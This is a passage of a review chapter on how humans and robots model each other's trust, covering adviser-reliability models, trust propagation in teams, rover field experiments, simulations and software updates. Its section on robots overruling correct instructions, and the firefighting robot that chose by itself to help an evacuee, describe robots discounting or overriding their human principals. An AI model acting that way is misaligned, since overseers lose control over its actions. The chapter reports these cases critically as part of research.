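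In the experiment, 28 people each completed five rounds with a real robot. Half worked with this planner, and half with a standard one that inferred the shopping list but did not model abilities. Teams with this planner scored significantly higher over the last three rounds (p = 0.002). The comparison doesn't separate the gain from understanding the person's limits from the gain from teaching the person about the robot's, because the standard planner did neither.

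People also reported more trust in the robot with the new planner, but this evidence is weaker. The researchers compared answers to four questions at the end, and the p-value for trust, 0.037, would not pass a standard correction for four tests. The groups did not differ significantly on whether the robot seemed to understand their abilities or intentions. The researchers also excluded four people who said that the robot was worse than they were at picking up the cleaner, which they could not pick up at all. These people may not have been paying attention, but the robot was also supposed to correct false beliefs of this kind.

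### Whether someone can do a task, and whether they will

Researchers call a robot's estimate of how far it can rely on a person "artificial trust". Hebert Azevedo-Sa and colleagues introduced the term in 2021, according to Centeio Jorge's 2026 Delft University of Technology dissertation, *Modelling Artificial Trust for Effective Human-AI Teamwork*. Their model covers both a person's trust in a robot and a robot's trust in a person, and it matches a teammate's capabilities to the demands of a task.

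For example, suppose a robot estimates that the most a person can lift is between 8 and 14 kg, with every value equally likely. The chance that they can lift a pan is 100% if it weighs 5 kg, 67% if it weighs 10 kg and 33% if it weighs 12 kg. If the robot sees them lift 11 kg, the range narrows to between 11 and 14 kg, and the chance for the 12 kg pan rises to 67%. The person could estimate the robot's strength in the same way. With estimates for both teammates, planning software can give each pan to whichever is more likely to manage it.

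This method leaves out whether the person will choose to lift the pan. *Assessing Artificial Trust in Human-Agent Teams* (Centeio Jorge, Tielman and Jonker, 2022) accounts for this by dividing artificial trust into beliefs about competence and willingness. Combining the two into one score can hide what the robot should do. A skilled but reluctant helper might have a 90% chance of being able to do the task and a 50% chance of agreeing to it. For a keen beginner, the figures might be reversed. Multiplying them gives 45% for both people, but the beginner needs help, while the reluctant helper may need a reason to do the task, or a different job.

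A robot can't directly observe what a person values or can do, so the Delft researchers looked for behaviour that might reveal it. They started from Mayer's three qualities of a trustworthy person and tested possible cues with 54 people in an online supermarket. Two software agents, X and Z, kept asking for products. The participant chose which agent to help, fetched the product and pressed a button to report collecting it. They could also give up, or lie by pressing the button without the product. A lie gained them 10 personal points but lost the team 5.

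| Quality | Behaviour that the software recorded |
|---|---|
| Ability | Time and number of steps needed to fetch a product |
| Benevolence | Whether the person helped one agent more than the other |
| Integrity | Lies, abandoned tasks, and whether either agent got more of them |

The cues matched people's descriptions of themselves only loosely. People who rated themselves as more trustworthy tended to fulfil a larger share of agent X's requests (correlation 0.46), and those who rated themselves as more benevolent tended to help agent X more (correlation 0.29). Self-rated ability was at best weakly related to speed, and unrelated to the number of steps. Hardly anyone lied or gave up, so the experiment couldn't properly test the cues for integrity.

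Participants' own accounts of their strategy suggest that much of what they did had a simpler explanation than concern for agent X. Of the 50 people who answered a question about their goals, 39 said that they tried to collect as many products as possible. About half chose products that looked easy to find, and about half chose ones that were close. Only two said that they aimed to help agent X in particular. If agent X asked for nearby products more often, someone who just wanted to walk less would seem to care about agent X. A robot should therefore account for the effort and reward of each task before it draws conclusions about someone's character.

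Centeio Jorge acknowledges the more basic problem that nobody has a true measure of human trustworthiness to check such estimates against. People's ratings of themselves can be wrong, and researchers who choose both the cues and the task may confirm their own assumptions. As a partial solution, she suggests testing whether a team does better with the model than with a simple alternative that rates everyone as equally trustworthy.

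Robots can avoid some of this guesswork by asking. In another Delft study, 72 people worked with two virtual robots to rescue victims from dry land and water. One robot divided the areas by how willing people said they were to work in each, and the other divided them equally by effort. Half the participants could change the plan. Participants wanted robots to consider their willingness when the task wasn't critical, but preferred efficiency when it was urgent. Being able to change the plan seemed to make people more engaged.

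The researchers had told participants that they disliked going into the water and should spend as little time there as possible, so the study is better evidence of how people react when a robot accounts for a stated preference than of how strongly they hold their own preferences.

### Advice from someone whose reliability changes

A person who gives excellent advice in the morning may give poor advice by the end of a long shift. In *Learning to Trust*, Asmar and Kochenderfer (2025) present a method that lets a robot or software agent estimate an adviser's changing reliability. They tested it only in simulation, with software as the adviser.

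The method treats an adviser's reliability as a hidden state. Suppose three actions are worth 5, 4 and 3 points. A random adviser recommends each action a third of the time. A moderately reliable one recommends the best action 67% of the time and the worst 9% of the time, and a highly reliable one recommends the best 99% of the time. If the agent initially assigns equal probability to these three types, hearing the worst action recommended raises the probability that the adviser is random to 79%, while hearing the best one recommended lowers it to 17%.

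The agent can also decide when to ask for advice. In one simulation, it chased a moving target around a grid. The table compares an agent that learned how reliable its adviser was with one that always assumed the adviser was good. Scores closer to zero are better, and an agent with no adviser scored −10.8.

| Adviser | Agent | Requests per chase | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Assumes good advice | 21.6 | −15.0 |
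| Random | Learns | 0.3 | −11.3 |
| Excellent | Assumes good advice | 3.2 | −7.1 |
| Excellent | Learns | 3.0 | −7.1 |

The learning agent soon gave up on the random adviser and made full use of the excellent one. Another version assumed a 5% chance at each step that the adviser's reliability had changed. It recovered faster when good advice turned bad, but after about 33 steps without advice, roughly the length of one chase, it would lose most of what it had learned about the adviser. Asmar and Kochenderfer suggest linking changes in reliability to identifiable events instead, such as a new operator taking over.

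A second simulation shows how initial doubt can become permanent. Agents searched for valuable rocks and lost a point each time they asked for advice. The learning agents never asked, even when the adviser was excellent, because they initially estimated that advice was not worth losing a point. Without asking, they could not find out that they were wrong. An agent that assumed the adviser was good asked two or three times per search and scored 11.8, compared with 10.2 for an agent with no adviser.

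### Unfair judgements and private records

The same trap could lead a robot to treat a person unfairly. Suppose someone with a sprained wrist drops two heavy pans, and the robot stops handing them pans. Even after the wrist heals, the robot has no new evidence, so its estimate of the person's ability stays low. The person may also notice that the robot doesn't rely on them and stop offering to help, which would seem to confirm the robot's judgement. To prevent this, the robot could give older evidence less weight, occasionally offer a light pan, or ask about the wrist.

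These estimates are also sensitive. The supermarket software recorded every lie and abandoned task. A household robot that tracked strength, memory and willingness might reveal an illness its owner had told nobody about. Centeio Jorge notes that people have good reason to fear that being labelled "untrustworthy" could lead to losing a job or being refused a loan. An employer might read a low willingness score as laziness when the worker had refused a task because it was dangerous.

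Designers can reduce these risks by limiting each estimate to a particular task, deleting it when the work ends, and letting people see and correct it. Centeio Jorge favours explicit scores partly because people can understand and challenge them more easily than values inside a learned model. But an explicit score can still be wrong, and a worker may not feel free to dispute one that their manager can see.

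### When the robot overrules a correct instruction

A robot that models human error will sometimes treat good advice as a mistake. Suppose a delivery robot assigns a 90% probability to a corridor being clear, and a person tells it to take a detour. The robot considers two equally likely possibilities: the person is a good adviser, who names the right route 95% of the time, or a poor one, who picks between the two routes at random. The advice should raise the robot's probability that the corridor is blocked only from 10% to 23%, and lower its probability that the person is a good adviser from 50% to 22%.

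If rubble does block the corridor, the robot has discounted a correct instruction and will take the person less seriously next time. The problem gets worse the more confident the robot is in its map. If it starts 99% sure that the corridor is clear, its estimate of the probability that the person is a good adviser falls to 11%. Like the coffee robot, the delivery robot needs to allow for errors in its own map, and to check the corridor or ask for a reason before it blames the person.

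Bhat and Shi describe simulations by Milli and colleagues in which people sometimes gave orders that didn't serve their own preferences. A robot that acted on a good estimate of those preferences could do better for them than one that followed every order literally. But the benefit depends on how accurate the estimate is. The shopping robot that wrongly assumed its partner could lift anything would become confident that they didn't want cleaner, and might then ignore a request for it.

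The robot may also mistake a difference in priorities for an error. Asmar and Kochenderfer assume that the agent and its adviser want the same outcome. Suppose a person sends a delivery robot the long way round so that it doesn't wake a patient. If the robot is programmed only to minimize travel time, it would conclude that the person is a poor judge of routes and trust their directions less, when it should have learned that they value quiet.

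It is safer for a robot to question an instruction than to silently discount it. The robot should immediately obey an order to stop, because an unnecessary pause usually does little harm and the person may have seen something the robot missed. If someone tells a robot arm to leave a pan alone because it is hot, the arm can report that its sensor reads 20°C and keep its gripper away until the person answers.

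## What changes with larger teams and real missions?

Most of the models so far describe one person who learns about one robot by watching it work. In a larger team, each person may trust each robot to a different degree, so three people and two robots have six person-robot trust relations, and ten people and ten robots have 100. Someone who has never worked with a robot may also distrust it because a colleague described seeing it fail, and the robot has no record of that conversation.

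### Learning about a robot from a teammate

Guo, Yang and Shi (2023), in *TIP*, extend the Beta model to such teams. TIP stands for Trust Inference and Propagation. It keeps a separate alpha and beta, the stores of good and bad experience, for every pairing of a person with a robot. A teammate's report changes these stores, as the person's own experience does:

added to alpha = report gain × trust in teammate × (teammate's trust in robot − own trust in robot)

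This applies when the teammate trusts the robot more than the listener does. When the teammate trusts it less, the model adds to beta instead, using the size of the difference and a separate gain.

Suppose a firefighter's trust in a drone is 0.60, from an alpha of 60 and a beta of 40, and a colleague reports trust of 0.90. If the report gain is 50 and the firefighter's trust in the colleague is 0.8, the report adds 12 to alpha, and trust in the drone rises to 0.64. If trust in the colleague is only 0.2, the report adds 3, and trust in the drone rises to 0.61.

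The researchers tested TIP with 15 pairs of people and two simulated drones, one that detected threats with 90% accuracy and one with 60%. In each of 15 sessions, each person worked with one drone, chosen at random, and had three seconds at each of ten locations to decide whether there was a threat. They then rated that drone, sent the rating to their partner, and rated the other drone and the partner. The table compares TIP's typical error, on a scale from 0 to 1, with that of a version that ignores partners' reports.

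| | 90% drone | 60% drone |
|---|---|---|
| Direct experience and reports | 0.057 | 0.082 |
| Direct experience only | 0.085 | 0.107 |

These errors measure how well each model fits the ratings used to tune it, which is easier than predicting new ones. TIP also has six adjustable numbers for each person and drone, compared with four in the simpler version, and each set of ratings contains only 16 values. The simpler version was also at a disadvantage because it can't change its estimate of a drone during sessions when the person used the other one. The experiment is good evidence that people use a teammate's rating when they have little other information, but weaker evidence for this formula.

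Under the formula, nothing changes if the colleague also puts trust at 0.60, although a second opinion that agrees should make the firefighter more certain. If the colleague repeats a rating of 0.90 every day because of one good mission last month, the firefighter's trust keeps rising without new evidence. A robot using TIP would therefore need to know what each report is based on.

It would also need to hear the reports. *Modeling and Evaluating Trust Dynamics in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Task Allocation* asks people for ratings throughout the task instead of guessing, and combines them across the team. Its model did particularly well with ten people and ten robots. But a full round of ratings in a team that size takes 100 answers, and a robot can't tell from a combined score which person is about to step in.

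### Teams with no history

Members of a rescue team formed at short notice have no direct experience of its robots and no colleagues who have worked with them. They have to start from swift trust, a provisional trust that lets strangers begin working together. They base it on their general willingness to trust, the setting, the robot's appearance, and what they know about its supplier.

Milivojevic, Yusuf and colleagues (2024), in *Swift Trust in Mobile Ad Hoc Human-Robot Teams*, studied this in a former department store in Bristol. They recruited 20 members of the public, a police officer and a firefighter. Each participant worked with two small rovers, driven by hidden researchers, to check a building for gas leaks after an imaginary fire. Participants scanned codes that stood for pipework. They earned one point for a safe valve and five for a damaged pipe, but they got the five points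 only if they called a rover over and waited while it inspected the pipe too.

For half the participants, the rovers stopped responding from the third minute to the sixth. The tablet displayed a warning about a possible communications problem, then responded to every call with a message that the robot was unavailable.

| | Full communications | Interrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Trust afterwards | 81.1% | 60.5% |
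| Messages sent to the rovers | 12.4 | 35.4 |
| Joint inspections | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Time taken | 6 min 15 s | 8 min 28 s |

The difference in trust between the groups is statistically significant, but the fall within the interrupted group, from 73.3% to 60.5%, is not, so part of the gap comes from trust rising among people whose rovers always answered. Joint inspections hardly declined, but people had no other way to earn those points, so their willingness to call the rovers again is weak evidence of how much they trusted them.

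In interviews, participants cited the university's reputation and the rovers' looks as reasons for their initial trust or doubt. One compared the rovers to little Mars rovers, and another dismissed them as toys. When the rovers stopped answering, some people assumed the rovers had more important work, and others called them rude or selfish. One participant first blamed the signal, then began to question the rovers' integrity after three or four failed calls. After communications returned, another participant would go back only to "half trust" because the rover might cut out again.

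Participants also judged the two rovers differently, for reasons that had little to do with ability. Most preferred the blue one because it happened to set off in the same direction as they did. Some thought one was much faster, although the hardware was identical. So a robot in a team may gain or lose trust by comparison with another robot, even if its own performance stays the same.

### Enough trust for the next task

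Webb and Hunt propose that teams watch for such changes during a mission and respond before cooperation breaks down. They aim for "satisficing" trust, which is trust high enough for the task and its stakes. Suppose a success gains 1 point. In an empty building, where a failure loses 1 point, letting the robot act is worthwhile for anyone who expects it to succeed more than 50% of the time. In a building crowded with civilians, where a failure loses 19 points, the threshold is 95%. Someone who expects the robot to succeed 80% of the time can leave it alone in the empty building but not in the crowded one.

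Their proposal covers the whole mission:

1. Before it starts, people fill in a trust questionnaire, learn how the robots make decisions and where they may fail, and agree who controls what in which circumstances.
2. During the mission, software estimates trust from signs such as how often people delegate to a robot or override it. Each robot keeps one estimate of its teammates' trust in it and another of how far it can trust them.
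3. The team compares the estimates with what the next task requires. If trust is too low, a robot can explain itself, try to repair trust or show what it can do. Otherwise a person can take more control, which lowers the trust required. If trust is too high, the robot warns of its limits.
4. Afterwards, the team checks the estimates against its records and simulates what other responses would have achieved.

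Variable autonomy lets control shift between robot and person, so a robot that has lost trust can hand over control as well as try to win the trust back. An unreliable drone near civilians should hand over control, while a slow rover mapping an empty building can work alone. The choice between raising trust and handing over control should depend on how reliable the robot is. If it succeeds 80% of the time near civilians, persuading its partner to expect 95% would meet the requirement but put people in danger.

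### How much of the proposal has evidence behind it

Researchers have tested a few of these parts separately. The link between trust and moving in step with a robot, mentioned earlier as a possible way to detect lost trust, comes from the Bristol rover experiment. Webb, Milivojevic and colleagues (2024), in *Co-Movement and Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams*, compared how closely people's speed matched each rover's before and after the interruption, whenever the person and rover were within two metres of each other. People who fell further out of step with the blue rover lost more trust (a correlation of 0.65, p = 0.04). The correlation for the red rover was 0.42 and not significant, and neither correlation was significant in the group without an interruption. One significant correlation in four tests, with ten people per group, would not pass a standard correction for multiple tests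 and is too little evidence for a robot to act on during a rescue.

The evidence on explaining a refusal comes from the firefighting game mentioned earlier, which had 38 players. Halfway through, the robot declined to help for 30 seconds because it was evacuating someone the player couldn't see. It told half the players only that it was busy and told the others about the evacuation. Webb and colleagues asked players to rate their trust from 1 to 10 at nine points in the game.

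| | Before the refusal | Just after | End of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm busy" | 8.1 | 4.3 | 6.2 |
| Explained the evacuation | 8.0 | 4.7 | 7.9 |

The final difference is significant, but a longer questionnaire before and after the game showed almost the same fall in both groups (6.4 and 5.8 percentage points). The ratings also came from pop-up questions, which would get in the way on a dangerous mission, so a robot there would have to detect the same recovery from behaviour alone.

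The chapter does not report a test of the whole loop with people. It also does not show that software can combine these weak signs into a reliable estimate, or that missions go better when the software chooses when to hand over control. A person who suddenly receives control of a drone also has to understand where it is and what it was doing.

### Decisions that stay with people

Webb and Hunt argue that people should keep some decisions however capable the robot is. The law limits what a robot may do but leaves many choices open. For example, a robot watching a target building may find a civilian who needs help to get out. Whether it should leave its post depends on what the team and the wider society value. Webb and Hunt doubt that designers can settle such choices by programming values into the robot in advance, and they give people the responsibility for interpreting those values as situations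 arise. The robot should recognise the dilemma and pass it to a person.

Better predictions of what people would choose might ease the doubt about programming, but someone would still have to answer for the choice. That is the stronger reason to keep a person in charge.

This division of labour is hard to maintain. The robot in the firefighting game decided by itself to prioritise the evacuee over the player, which is the kind of judgement the framework reserves for people. Asking first would have taken time, and the player knew nothing about the evacuee. In Bristol, nobody could reach the rovers for three minutes. People can keep control of these decisions only if they decide in advance what a robot should do when it can't reach them.

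### A simulated team of ten

Researchers can use simulations to study teams that would be expensive to assemble. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams*, published in March 2026, models people and robots as separate software agents that move around a workspace, take on tasks and respond to one another. Its main scenarios follow five people and five robots for about 33 simulated hours.

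To validate the model, the study varied eight influences on trust and compared their correlations with trust to those in Hancock's 2021 meta-analysis. The correlations for reliability, transparency, communication and a person's general tendency to trust fell within the published ranges, but those for warmth, expertise, experience with robots and the amount of collaboration did not. The ranking of the eight influences broadly matched the meta-analysis.

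This is a modest test. The study had already used the same meta-analysis to set how quickly trust rises and falls, so the agreement partly reflects that choice. Correlations also depend on how widely a researcher varies each factor, and this study varied each one over its full range. The comparison used published averages, so it can't show whether any real person's trust would follow the simulated path.

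The most striking result is that the least reliable robots ended up with the most trust. The starting values largely explain it:

| Scenario | Robot reliability | Starting trust | Final trust | Change | Tasks completed successfully |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 70% | 50 | 58.6 | +8.6 | 51% |
| Trust recovery | 90% | 20 | 38.2 | +18.2 | 64% |
| High workload | 70% | 50 | 61.4 | +11.4 | 51% |
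| Unreliable robot | 40% | 70 | 73.2 | +3.2 | 33% |
| Optimal | 82% | 50 | 62.6 | +12.6 | 57% |

Trust rose most with the best robots and least with the worst. The unreliable robots still ended with the highest trust because the simulated people's initial trust in them was 70. The recovery team's high output doesn't show that low trust is harmless either, because that team also had the most reliable robots.

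It is still strange that trust rose with robots that were only 40% reliable. If trust depended only on results, total losses of trust at 30% reliability would be about 3.5 times total gains, with each failure counting 1.5 times as much as a success. In the simulation, losses were about half the gains. Something else in the program must have raised trust, and the paper points to the program's mechanisms for building and repairing it. Real people might lose patience with such a robot within an hour. The simulation is useful for checking what a set of assumptions implies, but a manager shouldn't use its trust levels to decide whether a real team is safe.

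### Weeks at work

Few laboratory studies last long enough to check such predictions. *An in-situ participatory approach for assistive robots* cites a review in which only five of 96 human-robot studies had more than one interaction per person. A longer experiment, *The Influence of a Robot's Embodiment on Trust*, had people work with either a physical robot or a virtual agent in ten sessions over six weeks and found no difference in trust. Brief comparisons of physical and virtual robots have found differences, so first reactions to a robot's body may be a poor predictor of trust several weeks later.

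Some of the longest field research on trust concerns aircraft. The US Air Force's F-16 fighters carry a system that takes control and pulls up when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017), in *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, interviewed pilots during the first year of its field study. Among test pilots who flew with the system earlier, trust depended on whether it avoided needless interventions and manoeuvred as a pilot would, and on whether training had demonstrated its reliability. These conditions fit the laboratory findings on performance and expected behaviour. But the system acts only in an emergency, so pilots have far less to observe than someone who works beside a robot arm.

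Factory studies involve robots that people work with every day. *Deploying Robots in a Production Environment* interviewed ten workers at a semiconductor plant about what they expected before the robots arrived, how they got used to them, and the consequences of working with them. Babamiri, Heidarimoghadam and colleagues (2022), in *Insights into the relationship between usability and willingness to use a robot*, surveyed 400 car workers to test whether trust helps explain why people are more willing to work with robots they find easy to use. Interviews can show how workers remember a change, and surveys can show which attitudes occur together, but neither measures how much trust changes after a particular failure.

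In workplaces, trust in a robot also depends on who brought it in, a factor that most experiments hold constant. Cameron, Collins and colleagues (2023), in *The Social Triad Model*, treat this "deployer" as a third party to the relationship. They planned a study at an aerospace firm that was already in dispute with a union over automation, but workers dismissed the researchers' assurances of independence and the study never started. The Bristol volunteers were more willing to trust the rovers because they trusted the university. At the aerospace firm, distrust of management made workers wary of the robots before anyone had worked with them, and a robot arm that explained itself perfectly would not have resolved that dispute.

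The importance of a robot's performance to trust is the laboratory finding with the best support outside the laboratory. The modeled rates at which trust rises and falls have much less support there, as do the effects of apologies and explanations. Researchers estimated most of these rates and effects from sessions of an hour or two, with volunteers who would never see the robot again.

### After a software update

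A software update, like a worn gripper, can change how trustworthy a robot is without changing how much people trust it. Pagliarani and colleagues point out that a robot's learned behaviour may improve while its user still thinks of it as it was in the first session. An update can also make one skill worse while improving another.

Suppose the table-clearing arm has successfully moved 80 of 100 wine glasses, which justifies leaving it alone under the first section's scoring. An update then lowers its success rate to 60%. A partner who hasn't heard about the update and counts every attempt equally will expect more than 75% success until the arm has tried to move about 34 more glasses and broken about 14 of them. If the partner knows about the update and gives the old record the weight of only ten attempts, that expectation will fall below 75% after about four glasses.

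Teammates can slow this correction down. Someone who last used the arm before the update will honestly report high trust, and under TIP that report raises everyone else's trust again. An update may also reach every robot in a fleet at once, so experience with a different robot of the same model is out of date too. A judgement about a robot is more useful to teammates if the person sharing it mentions when they last worked with the robot.

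The F-16 system shows that such changes are routine. According to Air Force Reserve Command, a flight-test unit tests fixes for problems found in the field and is working on a version that combines ground avoidance with a system for avoiding other aircraft. A pilot with good reason to trust the ground avoidance has no direct evidence about the new function.

Pagliarani and colleagues recommend structured first sessions in which people experience a robot's limits before they use it unsupervised. Similar sessions could follow a major update. The arm could announce which skills have changed, demonstrate them on a plastic goblet, and ask its partner to watch it handle the first few glasses. It should lower its confidence in its own record but leave its estimate of the partner's trust unchanged, because installing new software doesn't itself change how much the partner trusts it.

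Researchers could test this with a design like that of *Evaluating people's perceptions of trust in a robot*, in which participants interacted with a companion robot in a real house over three weeks. The robot made severe errors on either the first or the last day, and each condition ended with a staged emergency. A new study could replace the errors with an update to the robot halfway through and tell only half the participants about it. This would show how long people keep trusting the robot as if it had not changed.
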